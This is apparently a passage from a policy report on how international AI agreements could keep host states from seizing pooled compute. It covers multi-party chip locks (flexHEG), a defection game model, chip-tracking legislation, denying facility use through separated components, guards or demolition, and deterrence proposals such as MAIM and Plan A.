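For an agreement led by the United States and China, a sensible rule might require both countries' signatures and one from any of three other states. Neither power could then run seized chips for long without the other's consent, and smaller states could not keep them running by themselves. The drawback is that either power could shut down every pooled facility in the world during a crisis, though this would also do it some harm.

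Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which all the key holders would have to approve a change in the rules, but a smaller share, such as a majority, could extend the existing ones. A single government could then block new rules without shutting everything down. They also warn that if an extension required everyone's signature, a state that had found a way around the lock on its own chips could disable the others' chips by refusing to sign. A host planning a seizure would have a strong reason to do this, because it would then have the only large clusters still working.

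Majority extensions also have weaknesses. If there are only three key holders, two of them can force concessions from the third. A group could also publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose that chips report which rules they are running, and that the devices holding the keys number every signature so that no state can approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

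The parties also have to decide what happens if a key holder doesn't answer, which Ansari lists as an open problem. Silence has to count as a refusal, because otherwise a seizer could keep the chips running by cutting the network. Under the three-of-five rule, the chips can at least keep running when two states don't answer.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal for such a lock, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. They wrote it for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would control everything that goes in or out.

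The guarantee processor could check and report how a chip is being used without revealing the owner's secrets. It could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Key holders would sign regular software updates, and the guarantee processor would block any chip that missed one. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the secret keys inside and could destroy the AI chip.

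The guarantee processor can also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices can read them. A host that seized the site would then struggle to copy the weights to unprotected machines. This protection matters most under Plan A, where the pooled facilities run very capable models.

Rival governments would have to trust the lock, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept one that the other built in secret. Petrie and colleagues want anyone to be able to inspect the design. Aarne and Petrie add that inspection may miss a well-hidden weakness, and cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

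For states that can't cooperate, Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc make its own guarantee processor and that every device contain both. The device would lock if the two disagreed. This might raise the cost of security from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which is modest for an agreement of this importance. Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong motive to make them hard to open. They advise against letting one bloc make the only guarantee processor in the other's chips, because it could hide a flaw that let it switch those chips off.

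Ansari argues that locks for international agreements don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as they reliably show that someone has tampered with them. International nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras in a similar way. This standard is reasonable for covert cheating but too weak for an open seizure. After a seizure, everyone already knows that the host has broken the agreement, so the lock is useful only if it keeps the chips from working.

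### A game model of defection

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to estimate when a state would keep to an agreement based on flexHEGs. Two equal blocs each choose to comply or secretly cheat. If one discovers the other is cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to build advanced AI.

Compliance by both sides has a value of 1. Winning the race has a value of V, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. Let c be the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the probability that the first to cheat would win if there is no catastrophe. Cheating is a bad bet, and the agreement is stable, when:

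V × (1 − c) × w < 1

The example assumes that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the existing balance and that a race has at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Cheating is then not worthwhile, and the agreement is stable, if the cheating government's chance of winning is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%.

| Value of winning (V) | Chance of catastrophe (c) | Stable if the cheater's chance of winning is below |
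|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The result depends heavily on V, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. They chose 1.5 by judgement, as a compromise between the values for governments that mainly want to keep what they have and for those that always want more. If states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount, V could be from 2 to 10. The 10% figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race.

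In the model, a state has no incentive to cheat if the chance of catastrophe, c, is greater than 1 − 1/V, even if the state is certain to win the race. When V is 1.5, this threshold is one third. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/V, but that does not follow from their inequality.

The model is about covert cheating, but it also helps explain how a lock could deter a seizure. Suppose a host thinks it has a 90% chance of winning if it seizes unlocked chips. With V at 1.5 and c at 10%, the seizure is worth about 1.2, so the host prefers it to compliance. If a lock delays the host enough to reduce its chance to 60%, the value falls to about 0.8, and the host does better by complying.

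A lock can also make matters worse if the host quickly finds a way around it while everyone else's chips stay locked, because the host is then more likely to win the race. Aarne and Petrie note this risk for agreements that rely on automatic enforcement. The key holders would therefore need an agreed way to unlock their own chips after a seizure, even though using it would start the race they wanted to avoid. An agreement that only monitors chips has a different weakness, because both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips and can start a very fast race if the agreement collapses.

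Two of the model's assumptions fit the United States and China poorly. It assumes the blocs are equal, but the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so its chance of winning after a seizure would probably be much higher than China's. It also assumes that defeat by a rival is no better than human extinction. Most governments would prefer defeat, as Aarne and Petrie concede, so racing is somewhat more attractive than it is in the model.

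### How soon the locks could be ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones that matter most for a seizure are among the least developed.

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now |
| Tracking a chip's location with software | Near-term |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Remote disablement by withholding a licence | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
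| Multi-party control of training runs | Speculative; no prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop reliable locks, and that it would take about four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. On that estimate, an agreement signed today would have to work without reliable locks for roughly five to eight years.

Deployment takes so long because only new chips would have the locks, and existing chips would keep working without them. If world capacity continued to grow 3.3 times a year, today's chips would make up less than 1% of it after four years. However, an agreement that cut chip production would slow this replacement, and today's millions of unlocked chips would remain a large part of total capacity.

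Adding locks to existing chips would be faster. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) estimates that engineers could probably design and test one kind of flexHEG in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. Pooled facilities would make the fitting easier because inspectors would know where the chips were. But a quickly built version might not withstand a determined state, and Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

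Finke treats an agreement whose members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure as the optimistic case, and plans for an agreement without shared keys. The main thing deterring the great powers from breaking that agreement would be the damage to their reputations.

### The dispute over kill switches

Governments and chipmakers are already arguing about remote control of chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking technology in exported chips. A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should never have them. He argued that hackers and hostile states would exploit them.

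This is a serious objection to a switch that one company or government controls. Multi-party keys partly address it. If three of five keys are required, a hacker who stole one could neither keep seized chips running nor stop lawful ones. An attacker could still try to interrupt the renewals, and a flaw in the lock could affect every chip of the same design.

The US Congress is now close to requiring tracking, but not kill switches, through the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker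 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Congressional leaders plan to add the act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the plan needed. The act is not yet law, and as of 4 December the leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill.

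The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March. It gives the department a year to require a way of detecting diverted chips, and periodic inspections could be enough. The department could later demand stronger mechanisms, but perhaps not until about four years after the act became law. The quoted passages require companies to detect and report diversion, but none requires a chip to stop working.

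Nvidia has started to accept some tracking. According to Faisal, it said on 30 November 2026 that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

These measures could help an international agreement by recording where exported chips are. But they give the US government information about chips in other countries and do nothing to restrain it from seizing chips at home. Shared keys would require Beijing to give foreigners a key to Chinese sites, and it objects even to the current American proposals. In July it denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

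### ASML and TSMC

Companies may already be able to remotely disable the machines that make advanced chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML and its customer TSMC could disable extreme ultraviolet lithography machines if China invaded Taiwan. These machines use light to print the smallest patterns on a chip. ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable them remotely.

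Neither company has publicly shown how the shutdown would work, and nobody has tried it in a war. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, software and spare parts.

ASML could therefore protect the machines in two ways, by shutting them down remotely or by withdrawing the engineers and updates that keep them running. The MATCH Act, one of the three measures planned for the defence bill, would use this dependence on maintenance by requiring companies like ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

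Installed AI chips can run for months without their maker's help, so a lock on them would have to work even if the host needed no outside engineers.

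## Separating components and preparing sites to deny their use

Reliable locks for AI chips are probably years away. In the meantime, the parties to an agreement could set up a pooled facility so that whoever seizes it doesn't get a working cluster, an approach called facility-level denial. They could keep essential parts in another country, for example, or prepare a way to disable the site within minutes. The time this gains depends on how quickly the host can replace what is missing.

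### What a cluster needs

Besides chips, a training cluster needs a high-speed network, electrical equipment, cooling, and storage for data and saved copies of the model. The network consists of switches, which pass data between chips, and the cables and optical parts that connect them. A common three-layer design needs about five switch ports for each chip. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 500,000 ports, or about 4,000 large switches with 128 ports each, and these switches would fit in several lorries.

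Large power transformers, which bring the grid's voltage down to a level the site can use, usually take longest to replace. Power Magazine reports that the average wait was 128 weeks, about two and a half years, in a 2025 survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie. According to pv magazine (2026), PwC analysts put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Smaller distribution transformers take about 30 weeks on average, but Giga Energy's *Lead time delays for data centers* warns that the average includes small units for homes.

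The shortage may get worse. Johns Hopkins University researchers found that American supplies could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, according to *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that a trade disruption would increase the transformer shortfall to 25%. Even the United States imports about 80% of its new large high-voltage transformers, according to E&E News' *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*.

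Waits for the other parts are less well documented, so the figures for them below are rough estimates.

| Part | Normal wait for a replacement | How a host could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Months; indefinite under an embargo | Smuggling, or taking chips from other sites |
| High-speed network | Three to six months; about a year in the 2022 shortage | Taking switches from commercial data centres, or using slower ones |
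| Large transformers | Two and a half to four years | Moving one from another site, or using generators |
| Cooling | Six months to a year | Renting mobile chillers |
| Storage | Weeks to months | Buying ordinary drives |

Commercial buyers face these waits, but a government in a hurry can move much faster. It could take a transformer from a steelworks and move it in a few weeks, or use mobile gas turbines, as xAI did when it built its Memphis cluster in 2024 and was waiting for more grid power. The four-year wait is therefore a poor guide to how long a missing transformer would delay a large industrial state, though a small state would have fewer sites to take parts from.

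### Storing parts in different states

The host can order all the missing parts at once, so separating several components lengthens its breakout time only by the longest wait for a replacement. Suppose the chips are in one state and the switches in another, and the host needs six months to replace the switches. A well-prepared host that could otherwise train a 10^26 FLOP model in three to seven weeks would then need about seven months. Storing the switches elsewhere in the same country would achieve very little, because the government could seize both sites at the same time.

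The main weakness of separating components is that the host could hide spares. It could buy a second set of switches in advance for perhaps a few hundred million dollars, compared with the $3 billion that 100,000 H100s cost in 2025. Inspectors would struggle to prevent this because every large commercial data centre uses similar equipment.

Removing the network also leaves the host with a lot of useful hardware. H100s usually come in servers of eight, with fast links between the chips, and one of Nvidia's newer designs joins 72 chips in a single rack. A host without any outside switches could still run thousands of copies of an existing model. To stop that, the parties would have to withhold power or cooling as well.

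Keeping chips out of use is expensive if they would otherwise be doing lawful work. If 100,000 H100s last three to five years, each year in storage wastes $600 million to $1 billion of their value. The extra cost is close to zero for chips that the agreement already requires to be off.

### From a power cut to destruction

Four measures could deny a host the use of a site. The table lists them from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

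| Measure | Who triggers it | Speed | After a false alarm | Would the host accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power from across a border | The neighbouring state | Seconds, plus the life of any backup supply | Restart in days | Perhaps, if it is small and already imports power |
| Key parts held by an international guard | The guard commander | Hours | Reinstall in days | Possibly, if the guards are few |
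| Chips stored without their network | Nobody; it is already in effect | Immediate | Nothing to reverse, but lawful use takes months to arrange | Probably, for idle chips |
| Prepared disablement | Guards, an outside body or an automatic device | Seconds to minutes | Repairs take months, or the chips are lost | Very unlikely if it uses explosives |

Powering the site from a neighbouring country lets that country shut it down only if the site has no connection to the host's own grid. The neighbour can cut the supply almost instantly, but batteries would keep the site running for some minutes and diesel generators for as long as they had fuel. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 150 MW, which would take roughly 900,000 litres of diesel a day. An agreement could limit the fuel stored on site, and inspectors would easily notice the tankers needed to deliver that much. After the cut, the host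 would have to connect the site to its own grid, and the lack of a transformer would delay this. The arrangement would not work in Iceland, which has no power cable to another country, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let a foreign utility control its data centres.

The neighbour could also cut the power over an unrelated dispute. An abrupt shutdown breaks some machines and interrupts lawful work, but everyone can recover from it, so a power cut is the most suitable response when evidence of a seizure is still uncertain.

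An international guard could hold the top layer of the network, about 800 of the 4,000 switches, in a locked room. Removing these switches would split the cluster into about 24 groups of roughly 4,000 chips each. A 10^26 FLOP run that takes the whole cluster 12 days would take one group about nine months. The delay would be shorter if the host joined the groups with ordinary switches, which it could do at some loss of efficiency. If disconnecting and removing each switch took one person ten minutes, 20 people could remove the whole layer in just under seven hours.

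Storing chips without their network avoids this race, since nobody has to act during the seizure. Instead, the parties have to decide when to release the network for lawful use, and a rushed or corrupt decision would give the host everything it needed.

Prepared disablement means installing a device that breaks part of the site on command. The device could burn out the power supplies or network cards and spare the chips, so that the owner could eventually repair the cluster. Destroying the chips would cause the longest delay, because they are the hardest part to replace under an embargo. However, an accident at a site with 100,000 H100s would then cause a loss of billions of dollars, and explosives could kill the staff.

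### The secret plan to destroy Middle Eastern oil facilities

In the late 1940s the United States and Britain prepared to disable oil facilities in the Middle East because they feared that the Soviet army would overrun the region's oilfields, which American commanders did not expect to hold. The National Security Council's *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948) estimated that crews with the right materials could destroy refineries, tanks and other surface facilities within a few hours, but that plugging the wells with concrete would take 30 to 60 days.

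The resulting policy, NSC 26/2, took effect in January 1949. It allowed demolition only as a last resort and called for explosives in the oilfields in quantities too small to arouse suspicion, according to the National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948). The council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953) records that by 1953 the Americans had put explosives in three storage sites in the Saudi oilfields. They chose targets whose loss would leave the facilities beyond use or repair for six to 12 months. Britain, which was responsible for Iran and Iraq, planned to destroy everything it could.

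The planners apparently never told the host governments about the plan, according to the National Security Archive's *British Plans Envisioned Using Nuclear Weapons as an Option*. The 1948 paper conceded that the United States had no right to destroy a friendly country's resources in peacetime without its consent. But the United States and Britain were about to ask Middle Eastern states to help defend the region, and they feared the reaction if news of the plan leaked.

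The secrecy weakened the plan. None of the four oil companies involved would take responsibility for the demolitions, because they feared losing their concessions if the hosts found out. In 1952 Aramco, the American company that ran the Saudi fields, stopped planning for surface demolition and asked the US government to take the explosives off its property. Officials left the explosives there because moving them seemed more likely to expose the plan than leaving them.

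By the end of 1953, Aramco was refusing to help plan oil denial in Saudi Arabia without the Saudi government's agreement, which Washington had not obtained, according to the National Security Council's *Denial and Conservation of Middle East Oil in Event of War* (1953). The Council's *Protection and Conservation of Middle East Oil Resources and Facilities* (1957) records that the Americans gave up on demolition by civilians as impracticable in 1957 and left it to direct military action. A version of the denial policy lasted at least until the Kennedy administration, according to the National Security Archive's *Britain Considered Nuking Middle East Oil Fields if USSR Invaded, Documents Show* (2016).

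The plan was aimed at an invader, but two episodes in the 1953 report show how a host can block denial. During the Second World War, British crews in Iraq completed some demolitions early and postponed others until the enemy was close. The postponed demolitions failed because the Iraqi authorities guarded the installations and watched the British staff. In 1951 Iran nationalised its oil industry, and Britain lost the engineers who knew the refinery at Abadan. British planners' only remaining option was bombing, which they expected to cause widespread loss of life.

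A state hosting AI chips could copy both moves by posting police outside the switch rooms and replacing the foreign staff, well before it expelled any inspectors. An agreement should therefore treat either step as grounds for a temporary shutdown. It should also disclose every denial device and record the host's consent. In the oil case, the host was a friendly government that might eventually have approved, but a government that found hidden explosives in its own data centres would have a strong pretext for seizing them.

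The oil companies were much less worried about plugging wells, because they could present it to local governments as a way to conserve the oil. The 1957 policy still included plugging, in cooperation with those governments. Hosts of AI chips may similarly be more willing to accept equipment that has an everyday purpose, such as an emergency power cut-off that also protects the site from fire.

### Guards

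The company in Bahrain estimated that 100 men without advance briefing could carry out its demolition plan in 24 to 48 hours. All the companies warned that they could not guarantee success without soldiers to protect the crews. A pooled facility would need a similar number of people, because keeping 20 guards on duty at all times takes about 100, or about five per post to cover nights, leave and illness.

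Guards need only delay the host's army until they have disabled the site. A hundred could not defeat it, and even several thousand would lose to the American or Chinese army. If they have to remove 800 switches by hand, they must hold out for almost seven hours against soldiers who can cut through doors, but a few minutes behind a strong door may be enough if they can disable the network with a prepared switch. Spending money on a faster mechanism would therefore do more good than spending it on extra guards.

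The guards should not come from the host state, whose government could threaten their families or order them to stand aside. Guards from its main rival would be reliable but very hard for the host to accept, because it would suspect them of spying and planning sabotage. A force from several states is a reasonable compromise, provided that at least one is a country the host would be afraid to attack. About 12,000 Western troops served this purpose in West Berlin during the Cold War. They could not have held the city, but the Soviet Union would have had to fight the United States, Britain and France to take it.

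The host could also take the guards hostage. In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces seized several hundred United Nations peacekeepers and used some as human shields against NATO air strikes. A similar seizure might make governments with citizens in the guard force hesitate to act. The guards should therefore have standing authority to disable the site if soldiers break in, without calling their capitals first. The risk of a mistaken decision is acceptable for reversible measures. Before the guards destroyed the chips, the parties would probably want a second approval from outside the site, although the host might block it by cutting communications.

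### "Broken Nest"

The oil plan was secret because its purpose was to deny the oil to an invader. A denial plan can also deter a seizure, but only if the host knows about it and believes it will be carried out. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan publicly threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that conquest would leave Chinese industry short of chips.

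McKinney and Harris recognise that China might doubt Taiwan would destroy its own most valuable industry. They suggest a mechanism that would trigger the destruction automatically once an invasion was confirmed, and plans to evacuate the engineers. They cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron ore mines during the Second World War to deter a German attack.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* objects that China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, so destroying the plants would not change Beijing's decision. Eric Chan of the US Air Force argues that losing the plants would be minor next to the economic damage of the war. Cliff (2022) largely agrees with Chan in *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the proposal. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than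 $600 billion a year, and war would probably end them. But Cliff thinks that anything that adds to China's losses from an invasion helps a little.

These objections are much weaker for a pooled facility. China has political reasons to want Taiwan, whereas a government that seizes a data centre mainly wants the chips. If it expects to find them broken, it has little reason to try. The threat is also easier to believe, because the states making it would not be destroying a central part of their own economy.

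The Council on Foreign Relations also argues that destroying the plants is unnecessary because they would stop working without American parts and service. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that Chinese engineers would probably find a good enough solution in time. McKinney's argument is stronger for AI chips, because an installed cluster can run for months without its suppliers. McKinney now prefers a remote shutdown to demolition, but notes that China could cut the 15 fibre-optic cables connecting Taiwan to the internet before the shutdown order arrived. A guard on site could still act if the cables were cut.

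The political objection to destroying TSMC applies fully to AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that talk of destroying TSMC would make Taiwanese people distrust the United States, and Beijing has used such talk to encourage that distrust. Elbridge Colby, whom Donald Trump later nominated for a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC untouched, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy*. In January 2025 a Chinese government spokesperson replied that some Americans saw TSMC as a piece of meat they would destroy if they couldn't have it, according to the Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025). Opponents of an AI agreement could make a similar accusation about foreigners who are able to destroy the chips in a national data centre.

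An automatic device would make the threat more credible but accidents more likely. If each of 100 sites had a 0.1% chance a year of a false trigger, the chance of at least one accident in a year would be about 10%. With 100,000 H100s at each site, each accident would cost about $3 billion. An automatic trigger is reasonable for a power cut, but humans should make any decision to destroy chips.

### Idle stockpiles and data centres in daily use

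The best measure for idle chips is to store them in one state and their networking equipment in another. This sacrifices almost no work, and a false alarm can't damage anything. Explosives would add unnecessary risk in most cases, since a host that seized the chips would still need switches, power and a suitable building.

A data centre that serves the public has to keep running, but it doesn't need fast links between all its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a limit on the links between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow connection to the outside, which is enough to send text to users but too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. A group of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run on its own. The limit would probably require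 only minor changes to existing technology.

The limit was designed to make covert training harder, but it would also slow an open seizure, because the host would first have to install a faster network. It would not stop the host from running a dangerous model already on site. To prevent that, the other parties would need a power cut or prepared disablement. Data centres allowed to train large models need their full network every day, so they would have to rely on guarded switches and a fast cut-off.

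Measures that left the chips intact would not hold back the United States or China for long. Both could take replacement switches and transformers from their large commercial data centres, so the delay might be only a few weeks. Destroying the chips would delay them longer, but one power would have to let citizens of the other, or of a third country, control destructive devices on its soil. It would be more realistic for each to let a few foreign technicians operate a power cut-off inside its own largest sites.

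## Pooled facilities as targets for rival states

A host that seizes a facility might get past its locks, guards and power cut-offs, but other states could still bomb the building without equipment inside it or the host's consent. The threat of attack is therefore the last barrier to a seizure, and the only one that might start a war. Rivals could also attack when there has been no seizure, because they can destroy a lawfully run cluster as easily as a stolen one.

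### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that states already deter one another from trying to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage a state's project before it succeeded, and a state that expects this has less reason to start.

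The sabotage would escalate in steps. Rivals would begin by spying on the project. They could then secretly spoil training runs through hackers or insiders, and later use cyberweapons to openly attack data centres or their power supply. If this failed, they could bomb the data centres or threaten other things the state valued. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to spell out these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on an AI project for the start of a general war.

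They also advise building data centres far from cities. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people, which makes the threat more credible and retaliation less likely. They recommend letting rivals see into data centres so that states don't attack harmless projects out of ignorance.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not depend on a treaty, but pooling compute would make it easier to carry out, because every party would know where the chips were. Its early steps would be of little use against an open seizure, because secretly sabotaging a training run takes preparation and the host could disconnect the site and remove foreign staff on the first day. Other states might have to go from protest to bombing within weeks.

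### Protective actions in the MIRI draft

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains a similar threat. A party may take "protective actions" against any state, member or not, if there is credible evidence that the state is building superintelligence or is about to. The party may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

The draft treats these actions as a last resort. Sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, but a party can skip them in an emergency. The party must keep the action proportionate, limit harm to civilians and publicly state what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and the other parties promise not to retaliate or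 treat it as aggression.

One party can therefore decide alone. This allows a quick response even when the offender sits on the Executive Council, but it also means one government's faulty intelligence is enough to start an attack. The promise not to retaliate is the weakest part, because a host that has already broken the agreement by seizing the chips has no obvious reason to honour this clause when bombs hit its data centre.

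Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to suppress dangerous AI projects elsewhere. That is plausible if a small host state seizes the pooled compute. If the United States or China seized the facilities on its own territory, Article XII would give the other country a legal justification for attacking, but that country might be too frightened to do so.

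### Plan A's compute-destruction threat

Under Plan A, the location of the data centres is meant to make such an attack less frightening. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explained this in July 2026 in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada. These host countries are only examples, and others could volunteer.

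If the deal collapsed, China could send troops into Mongolia to seize the American sites, and the United States could do the same to the Chinese sites in Canada. Kokotajlo assumes the staff would destroy their chips before the troops arrived. Both sides would lose their new compute, with few deaths and no missiles landing near Washington or Beijing. Many American data centres are now in Northern Virginia, just outside the capital, and Kokotajlo thinks a strike there could easily lead to a world war.

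Under the second method, a remote lock, new American chips would need a regular code from China to keep running, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, because some politicians distrust technical locks and others would never accept data centres in Mongolia.

Only data centres built after the deal would be exposed in this way. Plan A holds back AI software but lets the stock of chips grow, so a race that began after the deal collapsed would be much faster than one that began before it. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is one year from superintelligence in 2029 and, with the extra chips, perhaps one month away in 2033. Destroying the new chips is meant to return everyone roughly to where they were before the deal.

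World compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay by Tom Davidson of Forethought. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Chips that existed before the deal would be about 1% of the total by 2033, so the present distribution of chips would soon stop mattering.

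Each country would also keep a reserve of chips in cold storage, out of its rival's reach and about as large as its stock before the deal. Davidson gives the shares that would be left if both sides carried out the threat in 2040.

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in use in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Reserves left after mutual destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% |

China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Carrying out the threat would therefore hurt China badly, even if the United States had broken the deal.

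The scheme also relies on the custodians to destroy their own chips. If the Americans in Mongolia surrendered or acted too late, China could capture the chips intact and hold up to 55% of the compute in use.

The host countries would gain a good deal of power from the arrangement. Kokotajlo suggests that Mongolia might receive money, part-ownership of some sites and information about what they are doing, and accepts that it could also destroy them. Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography, though they are sovereign states with their own interests. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so it could hardly refuse if either demanded access to the American sites in peacetime.

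### What attacks have done

No state has yet bombed a data centre to stop an AI project, but Iran has shown how vulnerable data centres are. On 1 March 2026 its drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. At one Emirati site, the fire brigade shut off the mains supply and the generators while it fought the fire.

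Amazon divides its cloud service in the UAE into three zones so that it can survive the loss of one. The strikes disabled much of two zones, and customers of banking, payment and delivery apps lost service. Amazon told customers to move their work to other parts of the world and warned that recovery would take a long time because of the physical damage. Iran's common Shahed drones cost an estimated $20,000 to $50,000 each, about the price of one H100.

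These were ordinary cloud data centres, not a guarded AI cluster, so the strikes don't show how well a prepared host could protect a pooled facility with air defences or by putting it underground. They do suggest that fire, water and a loss of power may be enough to stop the work, even if the chips survive. The Carnegie Endowment ranks the UAE lower among data centre locations if war delays projects there by a year and a half.

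Attacks on nuclear programmes are better evidence of how the targeted state responds. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under construction. Iraq responded by starting a larger and more secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them.

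Israel and the United States heavily damaged Iran's enrichment sites when they bombed them in June 2025. But Iran then restricted inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. A strike on a pooled facility could have a similar result if some of the chips survived, because the host could move them to sites that inspectors had never seen.

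A country that can't make its own chips would find them harder to replace than centrifuges, so a successful strike might delay a small host for years. China and the United States could rebuild sooner.

### Doubts about the threat

Mutual assured destruction worked partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the retaliation would be devastating. In 2025 Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, compared this with mutual sabotage of AI projects and concluded that sabotage would probably not work the same way. Governments may not know how far a rival has got, when to act or whether an attack would stop the project. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) also argues that proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. The LessWrong post *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* quotes the further objection that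 the Cold War had two main rivals, while AI has several.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't require perfect intelligence, because a government may hold back if it thinks its rivals are likely to notice and respond. This is a fair answer if the rivals have good spies and a large project has thousands of employees, but it doesn't much help a state that must decide whether to bomb a nuclear power based on what those spies report.

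Consolidation makes a seizure easier to detect, because expelling inspectors from a declared site is almost as visible as a missile launch. Other states still can't be sure what the host is doing inside, and the host may claim that it is only protecting its economy. Plan A would have the parties publish the activity of research clusters in real time, so other states would notice at once if the record stopped. They would still have to interpret whatever the host did before that.

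Davidson is more worried that states would see the violation and do nothing. Nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because they fear retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a state from destroying the cheater's data centres, because it would then lose its own. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between certain economic ruin and a race it might lose. Davidson expects strong pressure to choose the race, since the damage from destroying compute would be immediate and the danger from superintelligence still uncertain.

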